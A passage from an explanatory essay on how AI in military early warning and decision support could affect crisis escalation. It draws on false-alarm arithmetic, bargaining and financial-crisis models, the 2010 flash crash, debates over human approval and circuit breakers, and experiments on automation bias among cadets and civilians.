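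Ten times as many observations produce ten times as many false alarms, or about 10,000. If the new sensors cover more of the same quiet coastline, the alarms will include no additional real attacks. Engineers could make the system less sensitive, but it would then miss more attacks. Schelling writes in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a warning system may misidentify an attacking plane as a seagull or a seagull as an attacking plane, and that for a given amount of spending, reducing one error usually increases the other. Better AI can reduce both errors, but if a military uses the improvement to watch 50 times as much sea, its officers may still see more false alarms than before.

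A belief of one in 1,000 is far below a threshold of 0.50, so a government that made this calculation in peacetime would not attack because of one alert. But if a crisis has already led A to think that one observation in 1,000 comes from a real attack, the same alert raises the probability to about 50 per cent. If A starts at one in 100, the alert raises it to about 91 per cent, enough to pass even the higher threshold. The sensor is equally accurate in each case, and only A's belief before the alert differs. Precautions and secrecy that raise fear during a crisis can therefore make A more likely to attack in response to the same alert.

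### Better intelligence and harder bargaining

Information can also raise the risk of war without any alarm, by changing what governments demand from each other. Fey (2015) proves this in *Learning to Fight* with a model in which Country 1 proposes how to divide a disputed prize and Country 2 either accepts or fights. Country 2 knows which side would probably win a war, but until Country 1 receives a piece of news from a skirmish or a spy, it knows only that its own chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

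For example, suppose that a war would cost each country a tenth of the prize's value. With no news, Country 1 does best to demand 90 per cent of the prize, and there is an 80 per cent chance that Country 2 refuses and war follows. If Country 1 then gets bad news about its strength, it reduces its demand to 70 per cent. It is now less uncertain, but the risk of war rises to 84 per cent because the news makes it more likely that Country 2 is strong, and a strong country will refuse even the reduced demand. Country 1 could offer enough to satisfy almost any opponent, but it prefers to gamble on a better deal. These high risks follow from the model's simple assumptions and are not estimates for real crises.

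In Fey's example, good news reduces the risk of war to about 67 per cent. Good and bad news are equally likely, so the average risk is about 76 per cent, lower than with no news. Fey also shows that the danger disappears in the very long run, when Country 1 has learned almost everything. Before then, for some other values of the cost of war, a long series of reports can be very likely to make things worse. The model disproves the idea that less uncertainty always means less risk, but it gives no reason to expect that intelligence usually causes wars.

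### Bank runs and wars

Machines already make many fast decisions in financial markets, so economists have studied some of the same problems. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, adapt a standard model of currency attacks. A large number of investors, some human and some AI, each decide whether to run, by selling or withdrawing money, or to stay. A crisis occurs if the share who run exceeds the financial system's resilience, a number between 0 and 1. An investor who runs neither gains nor loses. One who stays pays a cost *k* and receives a larger sum *b* only if there is no crisis. Nobody knows the resilience exactly, so each investor makes an imperfect estimate of it and runs if that estimate is too low.

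In the basic version, a crisis occurs whenever resilience is below *k*/*b*. This threshold does not depend on how accurate the investors' estimates are, so AI that gives each investor a better estimate does not make crises more likely, but it does make them more abrupt. Suppose that staying costs half of what it could earn, which puts the crisis point at 0.5. If the estimates are spread evenly over a range of 0.2, the share of investors who run grows gradually from nobody to everybody as resilience falls from 0.6 to 0.4. If the range shrinks to 0.02, the same change happens as resilience falls from 0.51 to 0.49. Regulators who watch for early withdrawals would then get almost no warning, whereas they would get plenty with the wider range.

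Speed does move the crisis point. Danielsson and Uthemann assume that AI investors always get out in time when they run, while humans succeed only with probability *s*. If AI makes up a share *m* of the investors, a crisis now occurs below

(*k*/*b*) · [(1 − *m*) · *s* + *m*]

If *k*/*b* is still 0.5 and humans get out 60 per cent of the time, the crisis point is 0.30 with no AI, 0.40 when half the investors are AI and 0.50 when all of them are. A market with a resilience of 0.35 would be safe with only humans but would collapse once half its investors were AI. Fast investors hurt the others by leaving early, which gives everyone more reason to run.

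If many AI systems learn from the same data, they may also all pull out of a market because each expects the others to, even when the market could have survived. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI will probably make markets calmer on ordinary days but make rare crises worse.

The part about speed applies best to war, because armies may also gain by moving before their opponents. Better information could also plausibly make escalation more abrupt. Poorly informed commanders tend to react at different times, and the nervous ones who react early give diplomats some warning. If accurate sensors let both sides wait until the same moment, diplomats might see nothing unusual until both were moving.

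Other parts of the comparison fit badly. An investor who runs too soon loses only a little profit, but a government that attacks too soon starts a war, so governments should need much stronger evidence before acting. Two governments can also talk to each other, which thousands of investors cannot, and rival armies guard their data instead of buying it from the same supplier. On the other hand, a central bank can stop a run by promising in advance to lend automatically, and nobody can make a similar promise to two frightened governments.

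*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2010) is a closer parallel because it models armed conflict directly. In the model, each side may attack out of fear, and each assesses the situation a little differently. More weapons always help to deter an attack when both sides have the same complete information, but they can make peace either easier or harder to keep when assessments differ. As in the financial model, small differences in what each side believes can change the outcome. But these results concern weapons, and a model of how AI sensors affect two armed rivals would need its own assumptions.

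### Cheaper prediction makes judgment more valuable

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay doubt that AI will replace human decisions or necessarily make war faster. They argue that machine learning has made prediction cheaper, so organisations will make more predictions and need more of the good data and human judgment that go with them, just as people want more butter when bread becomes cheaper. They developed this argument further in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022).

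They use *prediction* to mean filling in missing information, such as whether the aircraft on the radar is a bomber. *Judgment* means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* uses rain to explain the difference. Software can forecast rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella. In the calculation about striking first, *p*, the probability that an attack is coming, is a prediction, while *c* and *g* are judgments that depend on how a government values its cities, its allies and its enemy's civilians.

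If people can settle these values in advance for every case, a machine can apply them thousands of times without asking again. If the values depend on details that nobody foresaw, each new prediction calls for another human decision. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect results to vary with the task:

| | Plenty of good data | Little or poor data |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals are clear** | Machines do well, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
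| **Goals are hard to define** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

A nuclear crisis belongs in the bottom right corner because there are hardly any past cases to learn from, and the values at stake are as hard to compare as any.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect opponents to adapt. If software becomes good at finding tanks, a clever enemy will stop using tanks, put them beside hospitals or feed the software false data. An enemy may also attack human judgment by spreading disinformation or turning allies against each other. For these reasons they think wars with AI could become longer and less decisive. This is an objection to the usual picture of machine-speed war, but it applies more to campaigns than to the first hour of a crisis, when an enemy has had little time to adapt.

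Prediction and judgment are also harder to separate in practice, and Johnson argues that the two will blur as commanders come to depend on AI. An engineer who sets a system to label an aircraft "hostile" at 60 per cent confidence instead of 90 has already judged which mistakes matter more, and may never have met the captain who uses the system. An increase in the value of judgment also doesn't make more of it available, especially to a captain with seconds to decide.

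### How better information keeps the peace

A single alarm is nearly worthless, but a second sensor can expose most false ones. Suppose an alert counts only if two of the warning systems described above agree, and their mistakes are independent. Both will be wrong about a harmless observation only once in a million times. An alert from both is then real about half the time, up from one in 1,000 for a single system. A third independent system would raise that to more than 99 per cent, and the three together would still catch about 97 per cent of real attacks. A military with many good sensors could therefore dismiss almost all of its false alarms, and AI could compare the sensors' readings quickly enough to leave leaders more time to think.

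The Cold War offers the best historical evidence that better information can reduce uncertainty. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles, but satellite photographs in the early 1960s showed that it had very few. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) argues that American and Soviet satellites ended the early Cold War's shortage of intelligence. The satellites later made arms treaties possible too, because each side could count the other's missile silos without asking permission.

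Early and Gartzke looked for a wider pattern in *Spying from Space* (2021). In an account for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they report that countries with reconnaissance satellites were less likely to be attacked in major military disputes between 1950 and 2010, even after allowing for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. They think the satellites deter attacks because they are well known and hard to hide from. An attacker who expects the other side to see the preparations can't count on surprise. The countries that could afford such satellites were few and unusual, so something else about them may explain part of the result. Still, this evidence is stronger than the evidence for most claims in this debate.

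Ordinary intelligence may help too. In *A Spy in the Fold*, Dictus analysed the daily intelligence briefings that US presidents received from 1961 to 1973 and linked high-grade intelligence to a fall of 7.5 to 14 percentage points in the likelihood of a crisis. This is also a correlation and may not be causal, because good intelligence may be easier to collect in places that are already calm.

More information might also slow leaders down. Hesitation like that of Perez's platoon leader would be a failure in a firefight, but it might prevent a war if a president reacted the same way. Horowitz suggests that awareness of AI's risks could make leaders more careful about where they use it. An adviser who receives one alarming report may pass it on, but one who also receives a confidence score, two other explanations and a conflicting satellite image has more to ask about. In a 2024 Taiwan crisis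 exercise hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, players delayed decisions while they examined the AI's reasoning.

Geist reaches a hopeful conclusion by the opposite route. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises Geist's argument that AI may help deception more than it helps surveillance. If a country can hide its missiles among convincing decoys, no enemy can be confident of destroying them all, so *g* stays low in the calculation about striking first, and deterrence holds. Uncertainty can therefore be stabilising when it concerns the location of the other side's missiles, but it would still be dangerous for a government to be unsure whether missiles were already on their way.

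### When each side is right

The effect of better information depends largely on what it reveals. Satellite photographs of fixed missile silos let each side count the other's weapons while its submarines remained hidden, so neither could hope to destroy all of the other's weapons in a first strike. AI that tracked those submarines continuously would also provide better information, but it would make a first strike more attractive to both sides. The pessimists' argument is strongest here because it does not depend on software errors, and better tracking strengthens it.

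Information also reassures more when both sides have it and know that they do. According to *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes*, France refused to sell Iraq satellite pictures during the 1991 Gulf War, and the United States had a temporary monopoly on watching the battlefield from space, which it used to win the war. A country that suspects its rival of having such an advantage may want to act before the rival can use it.

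Extra sensors help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Two systems that learned from the same simulated attacks, or that an enemy can fool with the same false signal, may agree and both be wrong. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance that the attack is real stays at one in 1,000 after the second alert. Officers who treated the two alerts as independent would put it at about one in two.

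People's trust in a system also matters, and Horowitz expects it to change over time. When a technology is new and fashionable, users are especially prone to automation bias. Later, even if the system has improved, people who remember its early failures may ignore a correct warning or a correct report that nothing is wrong. The optimists and the pessimists could therefore be right about the same system at different times.

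Finally, fast warning is safer when leaders can respond in ways that don't frighten the other side. The RSIS commentary suggests asking whether a response is visible to others, whether leaders can reverse it, whether it commits them to anything and whether it closes off later options. Waking analysts passes all four tests, while sending bombers towards the border probably fails most of them. If a government can begin with quiet steps, an early warning gives it more time to find out what is happening. But if it would lose its missiles unless it launched them within minutes, the quiet steps may use up all the time it has to decide. In a flash war, in which automated systems react to one another faster than people can intervene, the visible response would come before anyone had asked these questions.

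## Whether human approval can stop a fast escalation: the arguments

The usual proposal for preventing a flash war is to require a person's approval before an automated system attacks. Some specialists expect that person to catch errors and slow events down. Others expect that requiring approval would only delay an escalation between two automated systems, or would cripple a defence that has to be fast. Horowitz thinks it matters more whether a government trusts its nuclear forces to survive an attack. No flash war is known to have happened, so all of them argue from mechanisms and from comparisons with other fast systems, especially financial markets.

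### What a person adds

The simplest benefit of human approval is that it slows the exchange. Suppose two warships' systems respond to each other's moves within a second, so that ten moves take ten seconds. If an officer needs three minutes to approve each move, the same exchange takes half an hour, long enough for both governments to notice it. The officer may also have information that the software lacks, such as that the other navy announced an exercise that morning. And an officer can reject the machine's output, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he reported a missile warning as a malfunction.

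People and software also make different mistakes. Researchers can alter an image so that software misreads it while a person still sees what it shows. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) use such results to argue that a person should act as a fail-safe against the errors software is prone to.

But they doubt that the person will have enough time. A nuclear missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and supporters of AI in early warning hope that quicker detection will leave leaders more of that time. But a system that did well in tests can still be wrong about a particular warning, so somebody has to check it, and checking is slower when nobody can see how the software reached its answer. If the software detects a launch four minutes sooner but needs six extra minutes of checking, leaders lose two minutes.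 These numbers are only illustrative, as Amoroso and colleagues give no measured times, and officers have to check warnings from older systems too. Horowitz thinks faster detection could instead give leaders more time for careful thought.

Refusing can also be bad for an officer's career. An officer who overrides the software and turns out to be wrong can expect personal blame, as Amoroso and colleagues point out, while one who follows a bad recommendation can blame the machine. Requiring approval does not change this unless commanders also protect the officers who say no.

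### Five officers, one screen

A military could require several people to agree. Suppose that software mistakes a harmless flight for an attack and recommends a strike, which five officers must approve in turn. If each wrongly approves with probability 0.9, all five approve the strike with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If each does no better than a coin toss, wrongly approving with probability 0.5, the figure falls to 3 per cent.

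This calculation assumes that the officers' errors are independent, which is unlikely if all five look at the same machine-made picture. Suppose half the false alarms look convincing and the other half look doubtful, and each officer approves a convincing one with probability 0.9 and a doubtful one with probability 0.1. Each officer still approves half the false alarms, but about 30 per cent pass all five, more than nine times as many as before. With ten officers, 17 per cent would still pass, because the convincing alarms tend to fool the added officers too. If the errors were independent, ten officers would let through only about one false alarm in 1,000.

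Giving one officer a separate source of information, such as a radio operator's report that has not passed through the software, would therefore help more than adding another approver. Extra approvers also block some justified responses. If each of five officers approves a response to a real attack 95 per cent of the time, all five approve it only 77 per cent of the time. And if each takes a minute, they use five of the eight minutes that the warship's crew had in the earlier example.

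### The triage trap

Officers can also fail together because of what the screen leaves out. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), by a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, is named for a process in which software removes the alternatives before a commander sees them. In one example, the screen shows one building as the best target, and aircraft overhead have only a few minutes of fuel left. The commander can approve or reject the strike, but never learns that the software considered two other buildings, or that a weaker reading of the data suggested waiting.

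Training officers to be sceptical may help with automation bias, because the contrary evidence is available to them. But even a sceptical officer can't weigh a possibility they are never shown. People tend to build the best story they can from the information in front of them and ignore what might be missing. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this habit "what you see is all there is", and Amoroso and colleagues expect it to make machine-generated target lists more persuasive.

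Talbert describes a training exercise in which software searched a hotel's camera feeds for a particular person. The target left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise, and the software gave that camera a low priority because other cameras showed better matches. When another sensor suggested that the person had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the target by an uneven walk. The analyst could correct the mistake because the footage had been kept and a separate sensor had prompted the check. This is one participant's anecdote, but a military could require both stored footage and a separate sensor.

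Talbert mainly proposes that military doctrine specify when a system must show competing explanations, other targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer. For the aircraft approaching the warship, the display might have to show "attack", "patrol" and "airliner" together, with the evidence for each. Talbert would also have different people find the target and authorise the strike, and would require a one-sentence reason for each strike. The software would hide its confidence score until the analyst had recorded a first judgment, and questioning a target would take no more clicks than approving it.

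These measures take time and staff, and Talbert expects officers under pressure to invent workarounds or treat the written reason as a formality. The competing options could also become a formality if the same software produces them all, since it may offer two implausible alternatives that make the one it recommends look better. Talbert accepts that missile defence may have to run at machine speed, and wants the delays to apply to deliberate strikes with grave or irreversible consequences.

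### When both sides' systems react to each other

Even a well-informed officer controls only one side of an encounter. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* argues that human approval may delay an escalation without preventing it, and could sometimes make it worse. The paper is by Kyle Brown, a US Army battalion commander; Julian Gould, a mathematician; and Jesse Hamilton, a former bond trader and soldier.

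Engineers are likely to build systems designed to win battles, and for such a system, escalating may be the best immediate move whatever the enemy does. The same may be true for the enemy's system, and the two can then produce a war that neither government wanted. This has the structure of the *prisoner's dilemma*, a problem in game theory in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. An officer who joins this exchange partway through sees an enemy that really is attacking. If software reports Russian tanks crossing the Suwałki Gap, the strip of land between Belarus and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, a commander with a few minutes to respond cannot check the report properly and may approve whatever the system proposes. An unexpected human decision can also make the situation harder for the other side's system to predict.

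The reply is that a loop between two systems stops if either of them stops. If both sides need approval for each step, either can end the exchange at any step, and the slower pace gives political leaders time to find out about it. Brown, Gould and Hamilton are more persuasive about encounters in which only one side waits for approval, since its officers would watch their losses grow while they deliberated. They are also right that delay achieves little if nobody uses it, for example by calling the other side on a hotline. But their main evidence is a stock market crash, and they offer no data or formal model of military systems.

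### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), released the official account as a joint report on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the report at length and add their own analysis of the trades.

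At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading, regardless of price or time. This created a feedback loop, because the program sold faster whenever trading increased, even if other traders were only passing the same contracts among themselves.

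At first, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, and other buyers absorbed some of the sales. But the fast traders could take on only a limited amount. Kirilenko and colleagues found that they and other short-term middlemen together never held more than about 6,000 contracts net, a small fraction of what the fund wanted to sell. By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the buy orders waiting on the exchange had fallen to less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

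At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds, to stop a wave of sell orders from pushing the price down more than six index points, or roughly half a per cent. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then held an auction to set a new price, as it does every morning. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back where it had started.

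But the pause covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. Many of these trades came from ordinary customers' stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell if a price falls below a certain level. People had given these instructions beforehand, and nobody had to reconsider them while the market was collapsing.

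This history only partly supports Brown, Gould and Hamilton. There was a feedback loop that no participant wanted and that moved too fast for people to follow. But Brown, Gould and Hamilton call the high-frequency algorithms the "primary drivers" of the crash, while Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders behaved as they had on the previous three days. The trigger was a large sale that people had planned and carried out with a program they had given no price limit. A price limit might have prevented much of the damage without anyone approving each trade.

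The five-second pause is good evidence that stopping a loop can help even when the stop is too short for much human judgment. It probably worked by letting buy orders build up. The regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

### A circuit breaker for war

Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose a battlefield version of this circuit breaker. Governments would agree on an "escalation metric" that combined factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. Treaties would require every military AI system to contain the breaker. If the metric rose too fast, automated weapons and decision-support systems on all sides would pause or reduce their attacks. Sensors would stay on so commanders could see what was happening.

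A stock exchange can pause trading because every trade in a contract like the E-mini passes through it. Two navies share no such exchange, as Brown, Gould and Hamilton acknowledge. Each would have to trust that the other's circuit breaker worked and had tripped at the same moment as its own. In 2010 the pause in E-mini trading did not protect shares that traded elsewhere, and circuit breakers on two countries' ships might likewise leave their cyber forces fighting.

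The exchange could also monitor the price, which everybody could see and nobody disputed. Escalation is harder to measure because it depends on what each side considers significant. Sinking one ship with a crew of 200 may alarm a government far more than 20,000 soldiers moving towards a border, but a metric that counts combatants would rank the troop movement higher. The governments would need to agree in advance on how much weight to give each kind of action. In a crisis they would also need the same facts, although each would have reasons to hide its losses and movements.

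An aggressor could exploit any threshold. If the breaker tripped at 50 strikes an hour, an aggressor could carry out 45 an hour all day, or destroy a port in the first few minutes and let the breaker hold back the reply. Nobody could undo that strike afterwards, the way markets can cancel some absurd trades. Brown, Gould and Hamilton suggest designing the metric to catch subtler aggression and allowing defenders a proportionate response. They accept that defenders might lose some early battles, which they consider better than a wider war. But in an incident like the one involving the warship, both sides would probably say they were defending themselves and claim the exception for defenders.

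A country could avoid several of these problems by limiting only its own systems. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose mandatory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds and records that investigators can audit, but they do not say where the thresholds should lie. A country would need no treaty to adopt such a rule and could choose thresholds that suited its own weapons. For example, a navy that already requires an officer's approval for shots at aircraft could extend the requirement to shots at anything on land. The rule could break an escalation loop that had started by accident, though it would not stop a deliberate attack.

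### The person as a bottleneck

Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, think requiring human approval will fail in a large, fast war even if officers take it seriously. They argue that American policy is wrong to assume a person and a machine together will do better than either alone when combat is intense, because a late decision delays every decision that depends on it.

An officer who must approve each target that software recommends has been compared to Lucy in the American comedy *I Love Lucy*, who falls behind while wrapping chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps getting faster. If the software recommends a target every 30 seconds and the officer needs two minutes to examine each one, 120 recommendations arrive in an hour and the officer decides on 30. The other 90 are still waiting, and some of the targets have moved.

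Hill and Gerras expect officers to improvise, for example by bundling decisions. If the officer in this example approves targets ten at a time and spends two minutes on each batch, the queue disappears, but each target gets only 12 seconds. Officers may also accept recommendations with hardly any checking, or change the settings without permission so that the software decides more on its own. The army would still describe the person as being in the loop, although they would at best be on the loop. Unauthorised changes are especially dangerous because other parts of the system depend on the original settings, and the users of those parts believe the settings are still in place.

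A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a US publication on national security, makes a similar case, starting with cyber defence. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of how long attackers take, on average, to exploit a software weakness after its disclosure. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. If an AI system can write a fix but has to wait for a person to approve it, the attacker may exploit the weakness first. The essay argues that when the reviewer can't properly check the work, waiting for approval delays the defender without adding any safety.

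The essay does not call for removing people everywhere. It says reviewers still catch some obvious AI errors, and that most planning and intelligence work benefits from human judgment. Where review has become a formality, the essay proposes either slowing the system or narrowing its task until a person can really check it, or admitting that the system is autonomous and controlling it in other ways. Responsibility would then rest more with the people who built and tested the system and those who set its limits. The essay also recommends treating reversible actions with contained effects differently from actions that can kill. For example, repairing one's own software is much safer to automate than breaking into the computer that seems to be attacking.

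The weakness of control through design is that people have to set the limits before they know the situation. The fund that started the flash crash had given its program a rule that didn't take price into account. Military designers face a harder task because they can't test their system against a rival's secret software. Annett and Giordano agree that people's influence moves into design and policy as autonomy increases. But they warn that there may then be nobody deliberating at the moment of action, and that responsibility spreads across so many people that it becomes hard to tell who is responsible.

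The bottleneck argument also depends on volume, so it is strongest once a war has begun and thousands of targets are waiting for approval. Whether a crisis escalates may depend on a single shot, as in the case of the warship, and the officer then has no queue of targets to review. The officer may still have too little time, especially against an incoming missile, but a military can automate the defence against that missile without automating the decision to attack the ship or base that launched it.

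### Whether a government can afford to wait

Horowitz considers why a government might want to remove the person who approves a launch. Leaders who trust their *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, can tolerate an officer who hesitates over an alarm, because their threshold for striking first stays high. Leaders who fear being killed in the first minutes of an attack may want a machine that can launch without them.

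The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is an extreme example. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. According to most, if the system detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if the leadership was dead. Horowitz suggests that, by the same logic, North Korea or Pakistan might find automation more tempting than the United States does.

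Fast conventional war could create similar pressure. Leaders who thought they might lose within hours could authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, or plan to launch as soon as they received warning of an attack. A person would still give the order in either case, but with less time to decide or less oversight from superiors.

Russia doesn't fit easily with the view that states with secure nuclear forces are less tempted by automation. It has a large nuclear arsenal, yet it has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, including the Poseidon torpedo. Horowitz argues that Russia relies more on nuclear forces because it sees its conventional forces as weaker than those of the United States. That is plausible, but it means that confidence in retaliation isn't the only factor. Horowitz adds that autocratic governments may prefer machines because they distrust their own soldiers.

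AI could also make a government feel less secure if it helps a rival track its missiles and submarines. Horowitz doubts this will happen soon. Mobile launchers can move while the attacker relays their position and fires, and watching the oceans would require many quiet, long-lasting sensors with better batteries and communications. Horowitz accepts that the danger would grow if AI and these other technologies advanced faster than most experts expect.

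Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike would not stop two ships' systems from shooting at each other, though they might make leaders less desperate when deciding what to do next. Human approval and survivable forces address different stages of the same crisis, but they are also linked politically. Horowitz expects countries that doubt their ability to retaliate to be less willing to promise human control of nuclear launches, so the governments that make this promise most readily may be those with the least temptation to break it.

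### If a rival removes its people

The most common objection to human approval is that a country requiring it could lose to a faster adversary. The Cipher Brief essay warns that adversaries may let machines make the whole decision, in which case a country that waits for a person would be orders of magnitude slower.

How serious this is depends on what a country gains by removing human control while its rival keeps it. Suppose a government scores 3 if both countries keep people in control, 1 if neither does, and 0 if it alone does. If it scores 4 by removing control while the rival keeps it, removal is the better choice whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trusting the rival's promise would not change the result. But if the risk of an accidental war lowers that score to 2, the government does better to keep control if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do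 the same. Advocates of speed tend to assume something like the first case. The second is more likely for attacks that could start a war, where a few minutes' advantage may be worth much less than avoiding a mistake.

In both cases, each government benefits if its rival keeps people in charge. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) suggest in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that countries might even insist on this. A country could do so without trusting its rival's officers, as long as it feared them less than a machine that pursues military goals without compassion.

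It is hard to verify that a rival has kept its promise. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Software gives off no comparable signal, so a ship that needs an officer's approval to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't, and its crew could change the setting after the inspectors left. Examining the code might reveal more, but it would also expose weaknesses that the inspecting country could use. Experts also have no agreed test for how an advanced AI system will behave in a war.

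Biological weapons may be a closer comparison. The treaty that bans them has no formal verification system despite decades of negotiation, partly because private companies and laboratories around the world do research with both civilian and military uses. AI research is also spread across such organizations and has both kinds of use, and software changes faster.

A system's behaviour offers some evidence of whether a person approves its actions. If it returns fire within half a second, no person approved that shot. A slow response proves much less, because engineers can program a delay and an officer can approve without looking. Fujimoto and Benz suggest research into monitoring the computing power that militaries use for AI, but such monitoring would measure the scale of a system, not who makes its decisions.

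Horowitz also notes that outsiders can't directly observe how autonomous a system is, and proposes an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems as a more modest measure. It would be modeled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, under which the two navies shared information to avoid misunderstandings. Countries would tell each other about accidents and about the autonomous systems they deployed, without having to prove how those systems worked. Horowitz expects this to work best in peacetime.

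## Experiments with people: do they check the machine when time is short?

People who argue for human approval assume that an officer will sometimes notice when the machine is wrong. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Survey experiments give many people a short task and some advice. The results are fairly precise, but the task is nothing like a crisis. Wargames are more realistic because they put a few dozen experienced players through an invented crisis, but they usually have too few players to rule out chance as the explanation for a result. A few scholars ran much of this work, so the studies are less independent than a reader might assume from how many there are.

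### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

In the largest survey experiment, Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants could tell from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised five times without a time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. They then did ten more rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden.

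After most answers, a supposed teammate recommended an identification, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been through "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this with the *Dunning–Kruger effect*, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this view, complete beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot can judge when to question it.

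But changing an answer isn't always a mistake. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, where guessing would average 2.5, and someone who can barely do a task has good reason to take advice. The people who did badly in practice provide better evidence for the explanation. Among them, those with little background in AI corrected an error only about half the time when they changed an answer on an algorithm's advice, compared with nearly 70 per cent of the time for those with the most background.

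The experiment provides only limited evidence about time pressure. People changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which had a shorter time limit. But those rounds also hid one of the three features completely and always came last, so the shorter limit may not have caused the difference. From Horowitz and Kahn's description, the clock also seems to have run only while participants made their first identification. They could then consider the advice for as long as they liked, unlike an officer facing a missile.

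### Cadets and civilians

Few of those 9,000 adults will ever have to identify an aircraft for real. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports results from the same task given to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. It compares the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see the right answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it. The paper's headline figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are lower because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice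 was right.

This is the best evidence so far that future officers can resist bad advice from a machine, but Kahn and colleagues accept that it does not prove the cadets' training made the difference. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The civilians did the task in 2022, when people had much less experience with AI tools. A stronger test would randomly assign similar cadets to take an AI course before or after the experiment.

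Kahn and colleagues also conclude that cadets and civilians were equally reluctant to accept correct advice, which they rejected in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of rounds. These figures probably exaggerate distrust. The paper describes a count of cases in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 44 per cent of them. That makes about 519 rounds with advice, and the analysis covers 516. A cadet who was right from the start, and whose answer the AI confirmed, had nothing to change but would still count as having rejected its advice.

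Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when their teammate was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing, whereas for civilians the two figures were almost the same. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust. It would be sensible if the descriptions were reliable, but in this experiment a "well tested" teammate was no more likely to be right. An officer who responds to such labels depends on the honesty of whoever writes them, which may be the company that sold the system.

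### Staffs with an AI adviser

Identifying an aircraft from three features is much simpler than advising a president. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes an exercise at the Carnegie Endowment in which technology and regional experts worked through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They had a hypothetical AI assistant that could suggest military actions and explain the likely consequences. As mentioned earlier, the players delayed decisions to examine the AI's reasoning. Before relying on it, they wanted to know how it worked and why it made its recommendations, and to compare its advice with that of the human experts present.

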